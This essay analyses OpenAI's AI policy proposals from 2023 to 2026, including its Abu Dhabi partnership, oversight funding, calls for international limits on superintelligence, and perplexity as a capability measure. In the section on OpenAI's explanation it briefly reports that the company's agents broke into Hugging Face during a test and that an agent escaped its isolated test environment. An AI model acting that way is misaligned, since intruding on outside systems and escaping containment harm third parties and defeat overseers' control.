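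Spreading the computing power across several sites would make it harder to destroy in one attack, but the operators would have to guard model weights and account for chips in more places. None of the security conditions Lehane had proposed for exports would protect against a missile attack, and a site full of American technology next to an American base is an obvious target.

### The agreements of November 2026

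On 2 November 2026 Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who then watched OpenAI and Emirati organisations sign four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), an article from the state news agency, describes their terms.

The state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's models for operational, investment and commercial decisions. Mubadala, a sovereign investor, will use them to analyse investments and assess risks. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, is a party to both agreements and also signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI to spread the models through government, business and education.

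The other agreement is with the Abu Dhabi government, which is translating some of its policies and regulations into a form AI systems can read. The systems help officials check permit and certificate applications. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi wants to become the first "AI-native" government but so far has one pilot, on food imports. In April 2026, the federal government announced its own plan to use AI agents in half of government sectors, services and operations within two years.

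Checking food imports is an innocuous use of AI, and the traceability is a good safeguard because it helps officials supervise the software. Whether a citizen could challenge the officials depends on the political system.

### Testing the project against OpenAI's principles

The Emirates are a federation of seven hereditary monarchies with no political parties. The rulers appoint half of the Federal National Council, an advisory assembly, and choose the voters who elect the other half.

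There is also evidence that the state has spied on its critics. In 2016 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to install Pegasus, spyware that its maker sells only to governments, on the phone of the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor. They judged that the Emirati government was the likely operator. Two years later an Emirati court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison over his online criticism of the authorities. In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence operatives had helped the Emirates hack the devices of activists, journalists and foreign rivals. These events predate ChatGPT and did not involve OpenAI, but they are relevant to its principle that governments should not use AI to amass control, which matters most where a government has a motive to watch its critics and no elected body can stop it.

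The project also fits awkwardly with the other two principles. OpenAI wanted a free market with open competition, but a company controlled by the national security adviser is building the site, and that company's subsidiary is a party to three of the four November agreements. Other American cloud companies can use the campus, so there may be some competition among suppliers. OpenAI also wanted people to be free to direct AI as they choose, but its original offer of a ChatGPT localised "for their culture" did not settle who would decide what the chatbot could tell an Emirati about the ruling families.

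Lehane's three tiers do not clearly place the UAE either. It could enter Tier I as an ally, since it hosts American troops, although it has no mutual defence treaty with Washington. To qualify otherwise, it would have to commit to democratic AI principles, but the commitments that Washington and OpenAI have publicised concern China, diversion and investment. Tier II was defined by a history of diversion, and close ties to China do not amount to that.

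Two of Lehane's security conditions would also cause problems. G42 meets the condition on corporate control only if the Emirates are in Tier I. If Emirati officials put military data in the dispersed campus, as they are reportedly considering, someone would have to decide whether the ban on military work for human rights violators applies to the Emirates, and Lehane did not explain who.

### The case for and against the partnership

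The objection to the partnership is that OpenAI promised "a clear alternative to authoritarian versions of AI" that governments would use to consolidate power, then chose a monarchy as its first partner. A critic could add that OpenAI has put its models to work for the ruling family's government, oil company and investment fund, and that calling the project "rooted in democratic values" gives them a good name they have not earned. According to Schwartz, the early criticism in Washington came instead from China hawks worried about national security, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that the investment was "hugely beneficial for the United States".

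The best reply is that the Emirates have money, energy and a desire for AI, and Chinese suppliers would have been the obvious alternative if American companies had refused them. In exchange for chips, Washington also obtained a promise to cut AI ties with China. It can at least partly verify that promise, and can enforce it by withholding later shipments. This is a good argument for an American strategic partnership, but it does little to show that the partnership is democratic, because a country can move away from China without giving its citizens any more say. The argument also supports the campus more than OpenAI's part in it, because other American companies could have supplied the Emirates with AI, and the campus was meant for several of them.

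A second reply is that engagement gives ordinary Emiratis a useful source of information and help with their work, and gives OpenAI influence that it would lose by staying away. Kwon made a related argument when he said that OpenAI's job was to listen to what countries want to achieve. The company has leverage because it can refuse to deploy a model, but the published terms do not make access depend on how the government treats its critics. The information people get may still do some good, although a government that can monitor its citizens' devices may also be able to read what they ask.

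OpenAI's defenders can also point to the security conditions. Control over access to the models, reviews before deployment and checks on customers should make it harder for China to steal weights or rent computing power under a false name. But these conditions protect the technology from outsiders, and the democratic objection is about what the host government might do as an authorised customer.

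By November 2026 Altman was describing the relationship differently. In his statement on the agreements, he cited a shared commitment to "safety, accessibility and responsible innovation" and did not mention democracy.

### Whether the oversight initiative reaches such partners

OpenAI has recognised the danger of government customers, warning in its principles for national security partnerships that putting powerful AI "in the hands of any government risks concentrating power". It framed the remedy around democracies, both there and in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, published in July 2026. It said partnerships should help democracies protect their people while strengthening the institutions that hold power to account.

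On 18 August OpenAI announced a programme to put this into practice. Over the next year the company would give "democratic government oversight bodies" $5 million in training, technical support and credits, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026). It would also test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and software behind a government decision made with AI. The reviewers, not OpenAI, would control the evidence and findings.

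The announcement names no countries, so it does not formally exclude the Emirates, but in practice it offers them little. OpenAI wrote that overseeing governments is the job of elected officials and public institutions established for the purpose, not of the company. The Federal National Council can advise the Emirati government but cannot compel it. Any body overseeing the government would have to examine the work of the national security adviser, who also controls the company building the data centre.

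The initiative therefore strengthens oversight where some already exists. OpenAI could do more in countries such as the Emirates by making independent audits of government use a condition of access to its models. It already insists on approving everyone who gets access, and it could require audits without acting as the overseer itself.

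## The 2026 proposals for international limits, and why the position moved

Altman again called for international oversight in 2026, while OpenAI was still signing up governments. In a speech in New Delhi on 19 February, he called for both the democratisation of AI and a body like the IAEA. By the end of November, he and his colleagues had published several more proposals. They called for stricter limits as the year went on, but became vaguer about who would enforce them.

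### June and July: an organisation that could slow development

On 8 June OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit* (2026), by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. They wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts, reduce catastrophic risk, and make it possible for the world to slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. They thought this necessary because the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". They did not say what would trigger a slowdown or which countries would belong. Nor did they say whether anyone could inspect developers, which had been the core of the 2023 plan.

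The document also says that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". The first goal would speed up the development that the organisation might have to slow. Altman and Pachocki replied that alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, is too hard to solve quickly without AI's help. The third goal is a bigger departure from 2023, when Altman told the Senate that he wanted licensing for AI as it approached AGI. The two ideas don't contradict each other, since a government can license a product that everyone uses, but by 2026 OpenAI was proposing to distribute AGI and limit superintelligence.

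Altman was more specific in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. He proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He again cited the IAEA as a model, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards. Unlike the 2023 plan, this one would also follow the nuclear model in giving countries that accept the rules access to the technology.

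This is the clearest attempt in any of OpenAI's proposals to combine containment with diffusion. Access is a real incentive for a country that wants American AI and can't build its own, but a weak one for China, which has its own developers. Those are the developers an American-led forum would most need to reach. Access also depends on following standards rather than being democratic, so the Emirates could presumably qualify. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question and cited Brookings Institution analysts who wanted the G7 governments to accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

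### September: shared standards and Washington's refusal

On 9 September Lehane, by then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, reversed much of what he had asked for in March 2025. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on capability, and for international standards on when development should "slow or stop". He wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acted, although he had previously wanted federal law to override state laws. He also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, so his endorsement could affect little except the governor's decision whether to sign them.

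The reversal was also incomplete. In June OpenAI had published a blueprint for federal law under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models. But CAISI could only recommend changes, "not … approve or block deployments", according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The agency Altman described to the Senate in 2023, by contrast, could have taken away a developer's licence. The blueprint also still called for preemption of state laws on the same risks.

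OpenAI published its international plan on 21 September, two days before Altman was due to address the UN Security Council. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* has a section headed "The United States should lead". *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) reported that the company wanted the world's AI safety institutes to help set standards, working through CAISI, and wanted countries to share one way of classifying and reporting incidents. Safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, already exist, so this plan is easier to start than a new agency.

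*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France convened the Security Council meeting, the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He asked for common standards for testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing them.

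These requests fall well short of what the principle behind them requires. If even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe is unacceptable, somebody needs the power to stop a company that accepts it, and common standards don't provide that power. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

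Altman also returned to something like the 2023 meaning of "democratic". He said that for AI to be democratic, labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and "governments accountable to the people that they serve" had to shape those decisions. Less than six weeks later, he was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of OpenAI's agreements with a government that voters cannot remove.

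On 22 September, the day before Altman spoke, Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. His administration did not oppose all coordination, however. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just discussed with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. But by 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

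Instead, the administration made a voluntary agreement with American companies on 29 September. AI company leaders accepted independent audits and protections against models entering systems they should not, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Brockman attended the meeting for OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

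### November: a limit on capability relative to people

Altman and Brockman made their most ambitious proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that human control is both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Their two principles were that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

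Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Under the proposal, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control by building it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind.

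The 2026 limit is stricter than the one in the 2023 post. The 2023 cap on yearly growth would let capability rise every year, indefinitely, whether or not anyone had solved the safety problems. The 2026 version would hold capability at a threshold until developers could show that their safeguards worked, which could in principle take decades. But the 2023 cap would have had the backing of a new international organisation, while the 2026 version begins as an agreement among the labs.

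Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to those that did not. They left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence but did not describe how. The education researcher Stephen Downes therefore read the post as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes, *People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). His reading is fair to the post as written but too harsh on the idea, since a limit that can move is still a limit if someone other than the developers decides when to move it. Letting limits rise with human abilities may also create a loophole, because if those abilities include what people can do with AI's help, every better model would raise the limit for the next one.

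### Perplexity as a measure

A limit on capability needs a unit, which the 2023 post lacked. OpenAI now suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To calculate perplexity, a tester runs the model on text it did not see in training, records the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

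perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

Pachocki (2026) made the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He argued that modern AI's various techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that progress in prediction is therefore key to understanding progress in AI. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they show competitors where the company stands. Perplexity also has an advantage over the 2023 compute threshold because it registers all improvements in prediction, including those that come from better algorithms rather than more chips.

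Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the scores but raised two problems. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from text, so it misses what developers add later, such as training a model to reason step by step. Scores also depend on a developer's data and how it splits text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies.

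OpenAI's own figures show how much the first problem matters. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit set just above GPT-4 in 2023 would have done little to constrain reasoning models. Scores have since improved sharply, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and again to the next internal model, so the measure may work better for the coming generation than for the last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was partly an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubted this.

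Perplexity also compares a model with a body of text. The November limits are supposed to depend on how the model compares with people and whether people can monitor it, and perplexity doesn't measure either directly. Regulators could use it to decide when to run other tests, but someone would still have to design those tests and judge the results.

### The three sets of proposals

| | May 2023 | January to March 2025 | June to November 2026 |
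|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Projects above a threshold of capability or compute | Access to chips and American AI for China and countries aligned with it | How far superintelligence exceeds people |
| Who decides | Countries, then an international authority | The US government | A US-led forum (July); the labs by agreement, with society setting the end point (November) |
| Who checks | International inspectors and auditors | Federal agencies, if a developer volunteers | Safety institutes help set standards (September); no verifier named (November) |
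| What is spread | Models below the threshold | American chips, models and infrastructure | "Personal AGI" |
| To whom | Anyone | Allies and countries that commit to democratic AI | Everyone on Earth (June); those who follow the forum's rules (July) |

In 2023 and 2026 the main limit depends on how powerful a system is. In early 2025 it depended on who wanted it.

### OpenAI's explanation: the models got better

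In April 2026, Altman promised in *Our principles* that OpenAI would be open about why its principles changed. In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills that "we did not endorse in the past" because of the recent jump in capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said that month it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Lehane worried that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors on their own.

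Two accidents can also help explain the tougher proposals of the autumn. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, and in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its isolated test environment. The accidents do not explain the renewed interest in an international body, because Altman had already called for one in February and June.

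The jump in capabilities also does not explain OpenAI's position in 2025. Models improved a great deal between May 2023 and March 2025, yet OpenAI asked for less regulation in 2025 than it had in 2023.

### Continuity: the threshold was always there

OpenAI's defenders can answer that the 2023 post exempted weaker systems and warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar". On this reading, the company has always wanted to spread ordinary AI and contain superintelligence, and it talked about whichever was more pressing at the time.

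OpenAI had not abandoned international coordination during Trump's first year back in office, so its 2026 proposals had a precedent. The best evidence is *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which OpenAI published in November, six months after the Stargate UAE announcement. The company said that AI at around the current level "should diffuse everywhere" with minimal new regulation. But if superintelligence arrived at a speed humanity had not seen before, it said, governments of several countries would probably need to coordinate, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. OpenAI also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down.

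But continuity does not explain OpenAI's position in early 2025 well. The company then wanted testing to be voluntary even for frontier models, and it wanted federal preemption of state laws, even those that covered only the largest models, as SB 1047 did. A company that wanted light rules for weak systems and heavy rules for strong ones could have supported such a law, or at least proposed a mandatory federal version.

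OpenAI never specified the threshold, though it could say, perhaps correctly, that no 2025 model was near it. Meanwhile, the company's descriptions of systems below the threshold have become more impressive. In November 2025 it described existing systems as more like 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, and still wanted minimal extra regulation for AI of about that level. If the company can always place the threshold above what it is selling, the policy can stay the same while offering less protection.

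### Washington, China and money

The change of government is a plausible explanation for why OpenAI's policy in early 2025 left out international inspection. OpenAI published both of its policy papers within two months of Trump's return to office, and in January 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the company was adapting to the new administration. Officials who wanted American dominance were easier to win over with proposals for fewer rules and faster construction than with a call for international inspectors.

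Adaptation explains the omissions better than it explains the idea of democratic AI, because Altman had already divided the world into democratic and authoritarian AI in July 2024, under Biden and before the election. Nor does it explain why he asked the Security Council for international standards in September 2026, a day after Trump had rejected global regulation. The proposals do show some deference, since OpenAI wanted America to lead both the forum and the standards. The November post's call for labs rather than governments to agree on limits may be another concession to what Washington would accept. But Lehane had already suggested on 9 September, before Trump's speech, that companies could start "with or without government support".

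DeepSeek is a less convincing cause. OpenAI was already warning about China in the Blueprint, a week before R1 came out. R1 probably made the argument more urgent, because it gave Lehane a concrete rival when he wrote about "winning diffusion" in March. Competition with China helps explain why OpenAI wanted an American-led coalition, but not why the company returned to global limits in 2026, while that competition continued. In his July 2026 article, Altman used the rivalry to argue for global rules instead. He reasoned that rivals could agree on rules for a dangerous technology because the IAEA had operated while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals.

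Staff changes explain even less. Sutskever, who wrote the 2023 post with Altman and Brockman, left OpenAI in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who had led the company's research on controlling superintelligence with him. Their departure may have weakened the case for containment inside the company. But Altman and Brockman also wrote the November 2026 post, and Lehane wrote both the request for voluntary testing and the call for mandatory rules.

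The remaining explanation is OpenAI's need for money, sites and customers, which fits the timing in 2025. Between January and May, OpenAI announced Stargate and sought financial backing from Washington and then from foreign governments. "Democratic AI" gave these governments a political reason to do something that also helped OpenAI. The Decoder made a similar criticism of Altman's 2026 principles. It argued that his choice between a few companies holding power and people holding it through access to AGI left out the possibility of many competing providers. In its view, this framing let OpenAI stay at the centre while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation.

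Commercial motives explain OpenAI's 2026 position less easily. A company interested only in sales would not obviously pause its best models, at what OpenAI called "a real competitive cost", or publish scores that help its rivals. Altman said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). But caution can also serve commercial interests. Shared limits would stop a rival from pulling ahead during a pause, and Lehane argued that people and governments will not adopt AI they do not trust. The weakness of the commercial explanation is that it can fit almost anything, including a request for looser rules one year and stricter rules the next.

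A commercial motive would be easier to test for if OpenAI proposed a numerical limit. The company did not specify its 2026 thresholds, so, like the 2023 plan, they would not have stopped it from selling any particular product. If it backed a binding threshold that one of its own finished models exceeded, and accepted an outside body's decision to keep that model off the market, a purely commercial motive would be much harder to believe.
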